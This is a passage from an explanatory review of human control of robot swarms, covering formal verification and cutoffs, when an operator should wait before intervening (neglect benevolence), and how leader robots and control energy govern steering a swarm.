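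More detail can also burden operators. In Walker's last experiment, 22 people searched for targets with 32 robots, and one group also saw the links between robots and a graph of the swarm's size. That group did not find reliably more targets and reported a heavier workload. An alert that appears only when the swarm splits might require less attention.

### Checking the rules before launch

Engineers can use model checking to examine situations that no operator has watched. They describe each robot as a limited set of states, such as searching, avoiding and returning, with rules for moving between them. Software then explores every combination of states the swarm can reach, whereas a simulation samples only some of the possible runs. The software tests whether a chosen property always holds and, if it doesn't, produces a sequence of steps that leads to the failure.

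*Verifying Properties of Robot Swarms* applies the method to the alpha algorithm, which keeps a swarm together using only short-range radio. Each robot drives forward, avoids robots close to it and regularly sends a message to detect its neighbours. If too few neighbours answer, which suggests that the robot is leaving the swarm, it turns back. The paper checks whether the robots stay connected.

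The number of possible combinations of robot states grows very quickly with the size of the swarm. Ten robots with three states each have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations, and 1,000 robots have about 10⁴⁷⁷. If the robots are interchangeable, it is enough to count how many are in each state, which leaves 66 combinations for ten robots and 501,501 for 1,000. *Finding Cut-Offs in Leaderless Rendez-Vous Protocols is Easy* (2020) describes this shortcut. But real robots also have positions and headings, which add more combinations, and each check still covers only one swarm size.

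Checking that ten robots behave correctly does not prove that 1,000 will. If the robots share a radio channel with room for twelve, thirteen can overload it, and a check of ten would never reveal the problem. Small swarms can also fail where large ones succeed. If the alpha algorithm requires each robot to have ten neighbours, a swarm of ten can never satisfy it, because each robot has at most nine.

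### Proofs for every size

Parameterised verification means checking whether a property holds however many robots there are. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2016) note in *Parameterised verification for multi-agent systems* that this problem is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can answer it correctly for every system. *A Cutoff Technique for the Verification of Parameterised Interpreted Systems* credits this result to Apt and Kozen (1986).

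The reason is that a row of robots can act as a computer's memory, with each robot storing one symbol. If the number of robots is unlimited, then for any program that eventually finishes, some swarm is large enough to run it to the end. A procedure that could always tell whether a swarm of some size reaches a bad state could therefore tell whether any given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

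For some classes of system, however, checking a swarm of a certain size, called the cutoff, settles the question for all larger swarms. Kouvaros and Lomuscio give procedures for finding cutoffs in three classes, which differ in how the agents interact with one another and with their surroundings.

Suppose identical robots share a doorway that fits only one at a time, and whenever two waiting robots meet, one of them may enter. Two robots can't jam the doorway, because after one enters, the other has nobody to meet. With three, the two robots still waiting after the first enters can meet, and a second can then enter and cause a jam. Any larger swarm can jam in the same way if the extra robots stay out of the way. The cutoff is therefore three, and an engineer who checked only two robots would wrongly conclude that the design was safe.

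Now the swarm has a single digital token. Only the robot holding it may enter the doorway, and that robot can pass it on only when outside. With three robots, any one can hold the token, and the holder can be inside or outside the doorway, so there are six possible situations, none of which has two robots in the doorway.

The check of three robots also covers a swarm of 1,000. A single robot, C, could replace any 998 of them by holding the token whenever one of the 998 would have held it. Nothing would change for the remaining two, A and B, so if they could jam in the swarm of 1,000, they could also jam in a swarm of three. The check found no jam with three robots, so there can be none with 1,000.

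Not every property has a cutoff. If robots must pair up to carry loads, every robot can find a partner in a swarm of 1,000 but not in one of 1,001, and the answer alternates with each added robot, however large the swarm. *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks* (2020) notes that many systems have no cutoff even for basic properties. A cutoff may also not cover how long a task takes. The token prevents jams at any size, but 1,000 robots need about a hundred times as long as ten to get through the door.

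Another method, counter abstraction, replaces exact counts of robots with rough categories, such as "none" and "at least one", so that one finite model can represent swarms of every size. Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied it to the alpha algorithm in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*. In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, they gave a procedure for deciding whether a swarm has a given emergent property. Within their formal model, the procedure always gives a correct answer.

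### Where the assumptions fail

These proofs apply to a real swarm only if it matches the model. In the doorway example, a radio that resends the token after losing an acknowledgement could create a second token, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

Whether a swarm's behaviour can be predicted also depends on timing. *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring* (Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues, 2017) covers robots that move between points on a ring of unknown size. If all the robots act in step, a procedure can decide whether they will ever reach a forbidden arrangement. If each robot acts in its own time, no procedure can decide this for all algorithms, though it is decidable for a particular class of them. Real robots rarely act in perfect step, so engineers may have to add a shared clock or restrict the robots' rules to prove that a swarm will avoid a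 forbidden arrangement.

Robots may also join or leave during a mission. Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues show that verifying such open systems is undecidable in general, but decidable for one class they identify.

Faults can make robots that began identical behave differently. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a survey, reports Winfield and Nembrini's finding that a partly failed robot caused more trouble for a swarm running the alpha algorithm than a completely failed one. For example, a robot with dead motors and a working radio still answers its neighbours and can hold them back, whereas a completely dead robot is no longer counted as a neighbour.

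The model also usually leaves out the operator. Sycara and colleagues note that earlier verification work either ignored people or treated them as a disturbance. They built a simple mathematical model of the operator for use in verification proofs. It predicted the choices of their more detailed psychological model about 75% of the time. They attribute this limit to the variability of human decisions.

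### Probabilities and simulation

Many swarm rules involve chance, such as a random turn after a near-collision, so engineers need to know how likely a failure is. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano extend parameterised verification to such swarms. The general problem is again undecidable, and their procedure can settle only some cases.

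When engineers cannot prove how a swarm will behave, they can estimate the risk of failure from repeated simulations. In *Approximate verification of swarm-based systems*, Herd, Luck and colleagues (2015) argue for approximate methods because emergent behaviour cannot be reduced to the properties of single agents. If each simulation has a chance $p$ of failing, the chance of no failures in $N$ independent runs is $(1-p)^N$. When no run fails, setting this expression to 5% gives an upper limit on $p$ of about $3/N$, with 95% confidence.

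After a thousand runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 330. To bring that limit down to one in a million, engineers would need about three million runs without a failure. Even then, the limit would apply only to the swarm size and conditions they simulated. If the simulator leaves out gusts of wind, for example, engineers cannot learn how gusts affect the swarm by doing more runs.

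### Learned controllers

Some robots choose their actions with a neural network trained on examples or by trial and error. This makes both kinds of prediction harder. An operator can still learn from watching, but retraining the network may change the behaviour and make that experience misleading. The operator may not notice the change, because it may appear only in rare situations.

Engineers have to analyse how the neural network responds to a huge range of sensor readings, rather than check a short list of rules, and they have to repeat the analysis after retraining. If robots keep learning separately during a mission, they stop being identical, so a cutoff based on interchangeable robots no longer applies.

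Proof is possible in some such cases. Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell (2024), in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, extend parameterised verification to any number of agents that combine neural networks with explicit rules. The rules give engineers a structure to reason about, which a purely neural controller lacks.

### Before launch and during the run

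Before launch, engineers can sometimes prove that a set of rules will never produce a particular bad combination, such as two robots in one doorway. They can also prove conditional guarantees, such as that the swarm will reach consensus if the neighbour graph stays connected. They can estimate how often a swarm fails in the conditions they have simulated.

Operators can't establish before launch that the real conditions will match those a prediction assumes. They have to measure during the run whether the communication graph is still connected, how many robots have partly failed and whether the wind is stronger than in the simulations. The swarm's position half a minute ahead also depends on where it is and what it is doing now, so operators have to keep updating their forecast of it.

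Software can connect the two by monitoring the conditions on which a proof depends and warning the operator when one fails. The operator then knows that the guarantee no longer applies, but not what the swarm will do instead. The warning may also come late if the first sign of trouble is that an expected message doesn't arrive.

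## When does intervening make things worse?

A swarm can perform better if its operator leaves it alone for a time before giving the next command, though an operator who sees it about to do the wrong thing will usually want to correct it at once. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) call this property neglect benevolence in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*.

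A swarm can improve while nobody attends to it, because its robots are still coming to agreement after the last command. The commander at Fort Campbell relied on a similar effect by normally giving jammed vehicles time to clear the jam themselves. Researchers usually assume that robots that work independently only get worse when unattended. The term "neglect tolerance", another name for the neglect time in the fan-out formula, reflects this assumption.

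### How a command disturbs a swarm

In Walker and colleagues' simulation, the operator steered 40 robots by broadcasting a heading. Each robot's sense of direction was off by a different amount, often tens of degrees, so the robots set off in different directions. Every two seconds, each robot averaged its heading with those of neighbours within four metres, and the errors gradually cancelled.

An operator who sends heading commands faster than the robots can average out their errors keeps the swarm scattered. Suppose the operator orders four robots to go east, but they start out 40 degrees to the left of east, 10 to the left, 20 to the right and 30 to the right. If all four can sense one another, a single round of averaging their headings points them due east. Real errors rarely cancel exactly, but the average is usually much closer to the ordered heading than a typical robot's heading is.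 Each new command brings new errors, so the robots have to average again.

Scattered robots also lose contact with each other. These robots moved at half a metre per second, so two whose headings differ by 60 degrees can separate at that speed. If they start two metres apart and keep those headings, they lose contact after four seconds, which leaves time for only two rounds of averaging. Once the swarm has split, the parts can settle on different headings, and waiting widens the gap between them.

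The operator could also order the robots to keep a suitable distance from their neighbours, which held the group together. But the robots worked out their neighbours' headings by watching them move, and a robot moving sideways to correct its spacing looked like one changing course. Giving the order too early therefore disturbed their agreement on heading, while waiting too long risked losing robots.

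Operators may need to wait longer for a larger swarm to settle. When $n$ robots stand in a line and each senses only the robots next to it, connectivity is roughly $\pi^2/n^2$. The slowest part of their disagreement therefore takes about a hundred times as long to fade in a line of 100 robots as in a line of ten. Compact groups settle faster than lines, but they also slow down as they grow if the robots' sensor range stays the same.

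### What the theorem establishes

*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) formally defined neglect benevolence, and *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Sycara, 2016) sets out the definition. It applies to a system with a goal, a single command, and a measure of performance, such as the time needed to reach the goal. A state of the system is neglect benevolent if giving the command in that state leads to worse performance than giving it later. The system exhibits neglect benevolence if it has at least one such state.

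Nagavalli and colleagues proved that every stable linear time-invariant system exhibits it. In a linear system, each quantity changes at a rate that is a weighted sum of the current quantities and the input. The system is time-invariant if the weights never change, and stable if it settles down when left alone.

Waiting before intervening can help even with a single robot. In an invented example, the robot's speed in metres per second always equals its remaining distance to its goal in metres. It has just set off for a point 10 metres ahead when the operator decides that it should stop at 5 metres. If the operator changes the goal immediately, the robot starts at 5 metres per second, slows all the way, and takes 6.2 seconds to get within a centimetre of the new goal. If the operator waits, the robot starts at 10 metres per second and reaches the 5-metre mark after 0.7 seconds. Changing the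 goal to 5 metres at that moment stops the robot there.

The theorem guarantees only that such states exist, so it gives the operator no general reason to wait. If the old goal had been 10 metres behind the robot, the robot would have moved further from where it should be the longer the operator waited. The benefit of waiting also depends on the robot slowing down near its goal. A robot that always moved at the same speed would reach the 5-metre mark at the same time under either command. Real swarms also often break the theorem's assumptions, because the neighbour graph changes as the robots move, and robots have top speeds and run into obstacles.

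Simulations show large effects in particular cases. In one that Sycara presents, the operator redirected a swarm as soon as a new goal arose, and the swarm split, so only four robots reached the goal. When the operator waited, all of them arrived. In another, robots in a room had to change formation, and the best time to give the command was 20.6 seconds into the run, while 10 seconds was too early. A student poster by Thome (2014), also called *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, describes a demonstration of the effect on TurtleBots, which are small physical robots with wheels.

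### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and describe no real swarm. Let $x$ measure how far the robots are out of formation, and $y$ how far the swarm is from the place where the operator now wants it. At the start $x = 1$ and $y = 0$. The command already running tidies the formation quickly but carries the swarm away from that place:

$$x(t) = e^{-t}, \qquad y(t) = 1 - e^{-t}$$

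The new command brings the swarm back but tidies the formation slowly. Under it, $y$ decays at rate 1 and $x$ at rate only 0.1. The job is done when both are below 0.01. If the operator switches commands after $s$ seconds, with $s$ no greater than $\ln 100$ (about 4.6), the total time is

$$T(s) = s + \max\big\{\,10(\ln 100 - s),\;\; \ln 100 + \ln(1 - e^{-s})\,\big\}$$

The first term in the braces is the time $x$ still needs after the switch, and the second is the time $y$ needs. The swarm has to wait for the slower of the two.

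| Switch after (s) | Time $x$ still needs (s) | Time $y$ still needs (s) | Total (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.1 | 0 | 46.1 |
| 2 | 26.1 | 4.5 | 28.1 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 4.15 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 8.7 |
| 4.6 ($x$ reaches 0.01) | 0 | 4.6 | 9.2 |

The best moment to intervene is slightly before the swarm has fully settled into formation, when both errors would take the same time to disappear. Waiting until it has fully settled adds only half a second to the total time, while each second of intervening too early adds nine. These delays depend on the rates chosen, and with other rates, intervening late could add more time than intervening early.

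Sycara also notes that a swarm can meet some deadlines only if the operator delays. In this example, the swarm meets a nine-second deadline only if the operator gives the new command between about 4.12 and 4.41 seconds. The example falls outside the theorem because the new command changes the rates as well as the goal, but operators often have to make this kind of switch, for instance from gathering to flocking.

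### An experiment with a ten-second delay

Walker and colleagues had 21 people guide the 40 simulated robots around a field 100 metres square. Each field contained 40 hidden targets, and participants learned from a worksheet which regions had many and which had few. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm could pass over one without scoring.

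Every participant did the task under three conditions, in random order and on different maps. One had no delay. In another, commands took ten seconds to reach the swarm and information took ten seconds to come back, so participants saw the effect of a command only after 20 seconds. The remaining condition had the same delay, but the screen also showed where each robot would be if it kept its present heading and speed. This forecast stopped when the operator's next command would take effect.

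| | No delay | Delay | Delay with predictive display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |
| Target-rich area covered (m² per second) | 1.47 | 0.98 | 1.24 |
| Heading commands given | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |
| Connectivity | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

The delay reduced the number of targets found, and the predictive display recovered about two thirds of the loss. With the display, participants did not do reliably worse than without delay. Walker and colleagues conclude that the display removes the impediment, which is a little strong for a study of 21 people, particularly as the display recovered only about half of the loss in area covered. The result is still impressive because the forecast simply extended each robot's path in a straight line and ignored the averaging between neighbours.

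The researchers treat the rows for commands and connectivity as evidence of neglect benevolence. Participants facing a delay waited to see each command's effect before sending another. They sent about a third fewer commands, which gave the robots longer to settle, and the swarm stayed better connected.

The support for neglect benevolence is indirect, because with the delay participants kept the swarm better connected but found fewer targets. Waiting may have helped while out-of-date information did more harm, which would fit the results with the predictive display. But even with that display, participants found no more targets than they did without delay, although they issued fewer commands and kept the swarm better connected. A direct test would keep communication fast and require some participants, chosen at random, to wait a minimum time between commands.

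Participants also differed in how often they gave the order that held the robots together. Those who gave it often had better-connected swarms but larger errors in heading. When participants gave it rarely, more of their heading commands ended in agreement among the robots, but their swarms swept less ground. Both groups found about the same number of targets. Even with the delay, participants usually gave this order before they could see how the swarm had responded to the new heading.

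Research on this problem is still limited. *A review of human swarm interaction* (Barca, 2026) lists poor communications among the areas that need more work.

### Can people find the right moment?

*Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) tested the timing of interventions. Participants watched a simulated swarm move from a random arrangement towards one formation, and had to choose when to send it to a different formation so that it got there as soon as possible. The researchers could calculate the best moment and measure how far each participant was from it.

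People learned to approximate the best moment to intervene, and they did better with a display that showed the quantities the robots were bringing into agreement. Sycara suggests that the swarm is hard to read without this display because people recognise a group by its common movement, and robots changing formation move in different directions. The best moment may come when the swarm passes close to a path leading to the new formation, which has no distinctive appearance on the screen.

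The remaining errors were mostly from acting too early. *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms*, by Li, Nam and colleagues, reports that participants' commands "almost always precede the optimal time". In a swarm like the one in the worked example, acting too early does more harm than acting too late, so even a rule of thumb as crude as "wait a bit longer than feels right" would help. Participants in the experiment also repeated a task with only one decision to make, whereas an operator in the field meets each situation once and may never find out that waiting would have worked better.

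Software could choose when to intervene instead. In 2014, Nagavalli and colleagues presented an algorithm that calculates the best moment for linear systems. *On Time-Optimal Behavior Scheduling of Robotic Swarms for Achieving Multiple Goals* (Nagavalli, Chakraborty and Sycara, 2017) extended the approach to missions with several goals. It is less certain that operators would use such help. Li and colleagues asked 21 people to plan sequences of behaviours that would take ten simulated robots past obstacles to a goal. Eleven of them had the option of entering only the durations and letting software pick the best behaviours to fit. They used this option for about a quarter of their sequences, and their routes were not reliably shorter than those of the ten people without it.

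The software took up to eight seconds to respond and sometimes sent the robots towards the goal with an obvious obstacle in the way. The few frequent users found shorter routes, but this may be because they were better planners. The task required planning a whole route in advance, so the results are only loose evidence about an aid that advises "not yet" during a run.

### Too much influence

An operator can also do harm by overriding information the robots have gathered. Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall (2019), in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, simulated a swarm that chooses a site as honeybees choose a nest, by exploring, reporting back and recruiting others. A simulated operator tried to draw the robots to the best site, unaware that traps surrounded it. The traps destroyed at most 21% of the swarm when the operator could attract only robots that were already exploring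 nearby, but at least 80% when the operator could also send out robots from the base and make them ignore other sites.

The operator in that simulation was designed to be stubborn, and a person might have noticed the losses. But weaker influence limited the damage even if nobody noticed. Too little influence also has costs. In a search task described in *Levels of Automation for Human Influence of Robot Swarms* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2013), swarms needed some human direction to cope with obstacles and narrow passages, and more direction made them perform worse only beyond a certain point.

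### Waiting in an emergency

Whether the operator should wait depends on what they want to minimise. In the worked example, switching after 4.15 seconds finishes the job soonest, but by then $y$ has risen to 0.98. Switching at once is the slowest option, because the formation then takes 46 seconds to settle, but it keeps $y$ at zero throughout. If the old command is carrying the swarm towards a crowd, switching at once is the safest choice and the delay hardly matters.

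Requiring operators to wait therefore makes sense only while the swarm's current course is harmless. Drones flying at 15 metres per second travel 300 metres in the 20 seconds that Walker's participants needed to see a command take effect.

Even in an emergency, redirecting the swarm too hastily can make things worse. An order to turn away from the crowd may split the swarm, as in Sycara's simulation, and leave some robots on their old course. A stop command avoids this problem if the robots can stop safely where they are, because each can obey without first agreeing with its neighbours. The operator gains nothing by waiting for the swarm to settle before sending a stop command, though the command may take time to reach every robot. Software that times commands should therefore send stop commands immediately. If it delays other commands, it should notify the operator, who may otherwise assume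 the link is broken and send the command again.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on swarms in crisis management, argues that whether people can understand events and respond meaningfully matters more ethically than whether they "stay in control". This is difficult in practice for an operator who is deliberately doing nothing, because a swarm that is settling and one that is failing can look the same for the first few seconds. The spread of headings within each connected group and the number of separate groups help to tell them apart. While the spread is shrinking and the swarm remains connected, waiting may help. If the spread stops shrinking or a group breaks away, the operator has little reason to expect that more time will help.

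## Can a few leader robots steer the whole swarm?

An operator who steers a swarm through a few leader robots needs radio links only to those leaders, however large the swarm is. One leader can bring all the followers to the same heading, but bringing each follower to a different chosen heading is much harder, and on some neighbour graphs it is impossible.

### The leader-follower equations

Rahmani, Ji and colleagues (2009), in *Controllability of Multi-Agent Systems from a Graph-Theoretic Perspective*, start from the consensus rule and exempt the leaders from it. A leader's value is whatever the operator makes it. The followers keep averaging and treat a leader like any other neighbour. With one leader, whose value is $u$, follower $i$ changes at the rate

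$$\dot{x}_i = \sum_{j} (x_j - x_i) + b_i\,(u - x_i)$$

where the sum runs over the followers that $i$ can sense, and $b_i$ is 1 if $i$ can sense the leader and 0 if it can't. For all the followers together this becomes

$$\dot{x} = -L_f\,x + b\,u$$

where $L_f$ is the Laplacian matrix without the leader's row and column.

A swarm is controllable if suitable inputs can bring it from any state to any other in finite time. This requires more than bringing every follower to the leader's value. The leader must be able, for example, to bring three followers to headings of 10, 50 and 200 degrees at the same moment.

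The smallest failure needs only three robots. Take the row A, B, C from the consensus example, in which A and C can each sense B but not each other, and make B the leader. Then

$$\dot{x}_A = u - x_A, \qquad \dot{x}_C = u - x_C$$

and subtracting one from the other gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}(x_A - x_C) = -(x_A - x_C)$$

The leader's value $u$ cancels out. If A and C start 90 degrees apart, they are 33 degrees apart after one second and 12 degrees apart after two, whatever B does. The operator can turn both robots, but can't turn them away from each other or align them any sooner.

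The eigenvectors of the Laplacian matrix reveal such failures in larger swarms. Each eigenvector gives every robot a number, and together the numbers describe a pattern of disagreement that fades without changing shape. The row of three has the eigenvectors (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (1, −2, 1). The second is zero at B, so B has no influence on the difference between A and C. *Perfectly Controllable Multi-Agent Networks* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2018) gives the general test: a swarm is controllable from a set of leaders if and only if no eigenvector of the Laplacian is zero at every leader.

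None of the three eigenvectors is zero at A, so the same row is controllable if A leads. Because C lags behind B, A can swing B one way and then back so that B and C pass through their desired values at the same moment. They won't stay there, because C stops moving only when it agrees with B. Controllability guarantees only that the swarm can reach a state. If robots have to hold a formation, their own rules must include it, for instance as a fixed spacing between neighbours.

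### Symmetry

Rahmani and colleagues connect these failures to symmetry. If some followers can trade places without changing any of the links, including those to the leader, the leader cannot fully control the swarm. For example, A and C can trade places around B. Followers in matching positions receive the same influence from the leader, so the leader can't push them apart.

A ring with one leader is never controllable, because the robots on the leader's left mirror those on its right. The worst case is a swarm in which every robot can sense every other. All its followers are interchangeable, so the operator would have to drive every robot except one to control the swarm. Extra links usually help a swarm agree faster, but they can leave a leader with less control over individual robots. Rahmani and colleagues note the same trade-off for a leader with many neighbours.

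A swarm with no symmetry around its leader can also be uncontrollable. If six robots form a line and the second is the leader, one follower is on one side and four are on the other, so no followers can trade places. Yet the Laplacian has the eigenvector (1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1), which is zero at the leader. The quantity $x_1 - x_3 - x_4 + x_6$ therefore decays at its own rate, and the operator cannot change it. This line is also a counterexample to the same paper's claim that a line with an even number of agents is controllable from every position.

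A swarm that fails the test may still be partly controllable. *A Tight Lower Bound on the Controllability of Networks with Multiple Leaders* (Yazicioglu, Abbas and Egerstedt, 2012) gives lower and upper limits on how many independent quantities the leaders can control. With one leader, the lower limit is one more than the number of links between the leader and the most distant robot. If that robot is ten links away, the leader can control at least 11 independent quantities, counting its own value, whether the swarm has 20 robots or 1,000. The upper limit comes from sorting the robots into groups so that each leader is alone in its group and all members of a group have the same number of neighbours in every other group. Members of the same group end up at the same value whatever the leaders do.

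Robots link only to others nearby, and two robots side by side often sense exactly the same neighbours, which makes them interchangeable. If density stays the same as a swarm grows, it covers more ground and has more chances to include such a pair, so a very large swarm will almost certainly fail the test for exact symmetry somewhere. This does little harm, because the only effect is that two adjacent robots end up doing the same thing. *Further Analysis on Structure and Spectral Properties of Symmetric Graphs* (Tran and Ahn, 2022) reports that almost all large graphs have no symmetry, but that result is about graphs in general, not networks that link only nearby robots.

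### Control energy

Some graphs pass the test at any size, such as a line with a leader at one end or a ring with two adjacent leaders. But the test doesn't measure how large the leaders' movements would have to be. Control energy measures this as the total squared size of the input needed to bring the system to a chosen state. It doesn't refer to battery use. If control energy is high, the leaders must make very large movements, which may be impossible for real robots because their speed and range are limited.

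Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo (2013) give a simple example in *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks*. In a one-way chain, each agent's next value is half the current value of the agent before it, and the operator sets the value of the first. Each step down the chain halves the operator's pulse, so bringing the last of $n$ agents to 1 with all the others at 0 takes a pulse of size $2^{n-1}$. The energy is the square of the pulse size, $4^{n-1}$, which is about 262,000 for ten agents and 275 billion for twenty.

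They also prove a general limit for networks that are symmetric and stable. "Symmetric" here means only that each link works equally in both directions, and "stable" means that all values return to zero when the operator does nothing. For $n$ agents of which $k$ are leaders (the paper calls them control nodes), reaching the hardest target of a given size takes energy of at least

$$\frac{1 - \lambda^2}{\lambda^{\,2(\lceil n/k \rceil - 1)}}$$

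where $\lambda$, a number below 1, is the share of the slowest-fading pattern that survives each time step. The brackets around $n/k$ mean rounding up. With $\lambda = 0.75$, the formula gives these minimum energies:

| Agents | One leader | One leader for every ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78 | 78 |
| 20 | 24,000 | 78 |
| 40 | 2.4 billion | 78 |

With a fixed number of leaders, the energy needed to steer a network grows exponentially with the network's size. If leaders make up a fixed share of the agents, the lower bound on the energy stays constant. This doesn't prove that a constant amount of energy is enough, but Pasqualetti and colleagues show that it is for some networks. They divide the network into clusters and make every agent on a boundary between clusters a leader. These leaders cancel out the influence of neighboring clusters, so each cluster can be steered separately. The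 energy then depends on the clusters and the strength of the links between them, but not on the number of clusters. This method can require many leaders. When they divide a ring of 24 agents into six clusters of four, each cluster has two boundary agents, so at least 12 agents must be leaders.

These results assume a linear network with fixed links, no noise, no limit on the leaders' inputs, and an operator who wants to reach the hardest target. They also assume stability, which plain consensus lacks because the average of the agents' values never decays. But consensus has a similar problem. Pasqualetti and colleagues analyse a ring in which each agent repeatedly averages its own value with its two neighbours' values. By their formula, keeping the worst-case energy to 1,000 requires at least 12 leaders in a ring of 100 agents and about 120 in a ring of 1,000.

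The energy grows partly because of distance. In *Control Distance and Energy Scaling of Complex Networks*, Klickstein and Sorrentino (2018) calculated that the energy one driven node needs to control one target rises exponentially with the number of links between them. Several routes of the same length reduce that energy. Adding agents therefore raises the energy most when it puts some of them many links from the nearest leader.

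Very high control energy also makes the calculations unreliable. In *The paradox of controlling complex networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2015) simulated networks that were controllable in theory from a few nodes, but often could not get them close to the chosen state. In a one-way chain of more than seven nodes, rounding errors could grow by a factor of over a trillion. Adding a few more driven nodes in well-chosen places gave much better results. Neither paper models a consensus swarm, so the exact figures don't apply to one, but the advice to spread leaders through the network probably does.

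### Moving the group as a whole

The energy results concern the hardest possible target, which might be a pattern with every second robot facing east and the rest facing west. Operators seldom want such a target. Search, transport and escort tasks mostly require the whole group to move to a place or turn to a heading, and the robots' own rules keep the group together and the robots spaced apart.

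Moving the group's average is far easier. The pulls between followers cancel out in pairs, so only the leader's links can change the followers' average. With $m$ followers, of which $d$ can sense the leader,

$$\text{rate of change of the average} = \frac{d}{m} \times (\text{average gap between the leader and those } d \text{ followers})$$

If an operator wants to turn 20 followers at 2 degrees per second and four of them can sense the leader, the leader's heading has to be 10 degrees ahead of those four. With 200 followers, and still only four sensing the leader, it would have to be 100 degrees ahead. At that angle the linear rule describes headings poorly, because they wrap around at 360 degrees, so the operator would have to turn the group more slowly or use more leaders. Ten times as many followers therefore need ten times the lead, which is a far smaller increase than those in the table.

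Animal groups seem to use this kind of leadership. In *Effective Leadership and Decision-Making in Animal Groups on the Move* (2005), Couzin, Krause and colleagues simulated groups in which a few informed individuals had a preferred direction. The others had no preference and couldn't tell who was informed. Each informed individual balanced its preference against staying with its neighbours. Larger groups needed a smaller share of informed individuals to travel accurately in the preferred direction.

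This does not contradict the result that the share of leaders must stay constant to keep the control energy down. The informed individuals only had to choose one direction for everybody, while the energy result covers any combination of values. The uninformed individuals also had no preference of their own, so nothing pulled the group back when the informed ones turned it.

Couzin and colleagues also simulated groups with two informed subgroups that preferred different directions. If the directions were similar, the whole group travelled between them. If they were far apart and the subgroups were equal in size, the group chose one direction at random. If the subgroups differed in size, the group usually followed the larger one. Under the plain consensus rule, by contrast, followers of two disagreeing leaders settle at values between the leaders' values. An operator whose leaders receive conflicting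 commands might therefore see a compromise, a split or a sudden choice, depending on the followers' rules. In the simulations, informed individuals that gave more weight to their preferred direction steered the group more accurately but were more likely to break away from it.

### Do people find controllable swarms easier to steer?

*Interacting with Networks of Mobile Agents* (Magnus Egerstedt, Jean-Pierre de la Croix and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of whether the mathematics predicts what people find difficult. Eighteen people used a joystick to drive one leader in a network of seven agents, and had to form the network into an ellipse or a wedge. They saw the links briefly before each task but not during it, so they had to work out from the movement which agents were following which. They then rated the difficulty from 0 (very easy) to 20 (very hard).

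The table shows the average ratings. The second column gives the rank of the controllability matrix, which is how many of the six independent quantities the leader can control.

| Arrangement | Rank | Difficulty, ellipse | Difficulty, wedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, leader at the head | 6 | 5.8 | 9.9 |
| Line, leader second | 6 | 9.7 | 10.5 |
| Line, leader in the centre | 3 | 12.8 | 12.6 |
| Ring | 3 | 8.7 | 13.3 |
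| Star, leader at the edge | 2 | 14.5 | 14.8 |
| Star, leader at the centre | 1 | 16.5 | 14.6 |
| Everyone linked to everyone | 1 | 10.1 | 15.2 |

Networks with a higher rank were generally easier, with a correlation of −0.73 between rank and difficulty. Participants also formed the shapes more accurately in those networks. Egerstedt and colleagues call rank a strong predictor. That is fair for this experiment, but it rests on only seven arrangements, and two of the easiest were lines with the leader at or near the end. Rank also leaves a lot unexplained. For an ellipse, people found the fully linked network easier than the line led from its centre, even though the line has a higher rank. All the networks had seven agents, so the study can't show whether rank matters as much in a large swarm.

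Leaders that were more central in the network tended to make the task harder. A leader with many links can quickly shift the group's average, but this helps little in forming a wedge, because the followers have to do different things. The best place for a leader therefore depends on whether the operator wants to move the group or arrange it into a shape.

The followers' response can also depend on the direction in which the leader moves. Egerstedt and colleagues define manipulability as the size of the followers' response at a given instant relative to the size of the leader's movement. Suppose robots in a straight line keep fixed distances from their neighbours. If the leader at the head drives forwards, it pulls all of them along at once. If it drives sideways, its distance to the next robot hardly changes at first, so the others barely respond. An operator who expects an immediate reaction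 might think the followers have lost contact.

### Should followers know who is leading?

Under the consensus rule, followers can't distinguish their leader from other robots. Engineers can instead program them to recognise the leader and copy it. Walker, Amraii and colleagues (2013), in *Human Control of Leader-Based Swarms*, compared the two methods by asking people to steer simulated swarms to a series of goal points. Under consensus, each robot matched the average speed and direction of its neighbours. Under the other method, called flooding, each robot copied the speed and direction of the leader, or of a neighbour that had already copied the leader.

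People moved the swarm significantly more effectively with flooding than with averaging, but averaging had some advantages at low speeds and kept the swarm more cohesive and better connected. *Explicit vs. Tacit Leadership in Influencing the Behavior of Swarms* (Amraii, Walker and colleagues, 2014) reports the same trade-off. Flooding is faster because the command reaches each robot unchanged, while a robot that averages its neighbours' headings still gives weight to those that haven't turned yet. Averaging also makes neighbours move alike, which helps to hold them together. With flooding, robots close to the leader may turn well before those further away.

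The evidence is mixed on whether sensing errors do more damage under flooding. In simulations by Amraii and colleagues, errors did slightly more damage under flooding, but in their experiment with people, both methods suffered equally. Walker, Amraii and colleagues found more damage under flooding in *Control of Swarms with Multiple Leader Agents* (2014), and their participants had more trouble with errors when leaders were sparse. Flooding plausibly suffers more because each robot copies the previous copy. If every reading is independently off by about 5 degrees, the typical error is 10 degrees after four copies and 20 after sixteen. Averaging over several neighbours cancels some of this error.

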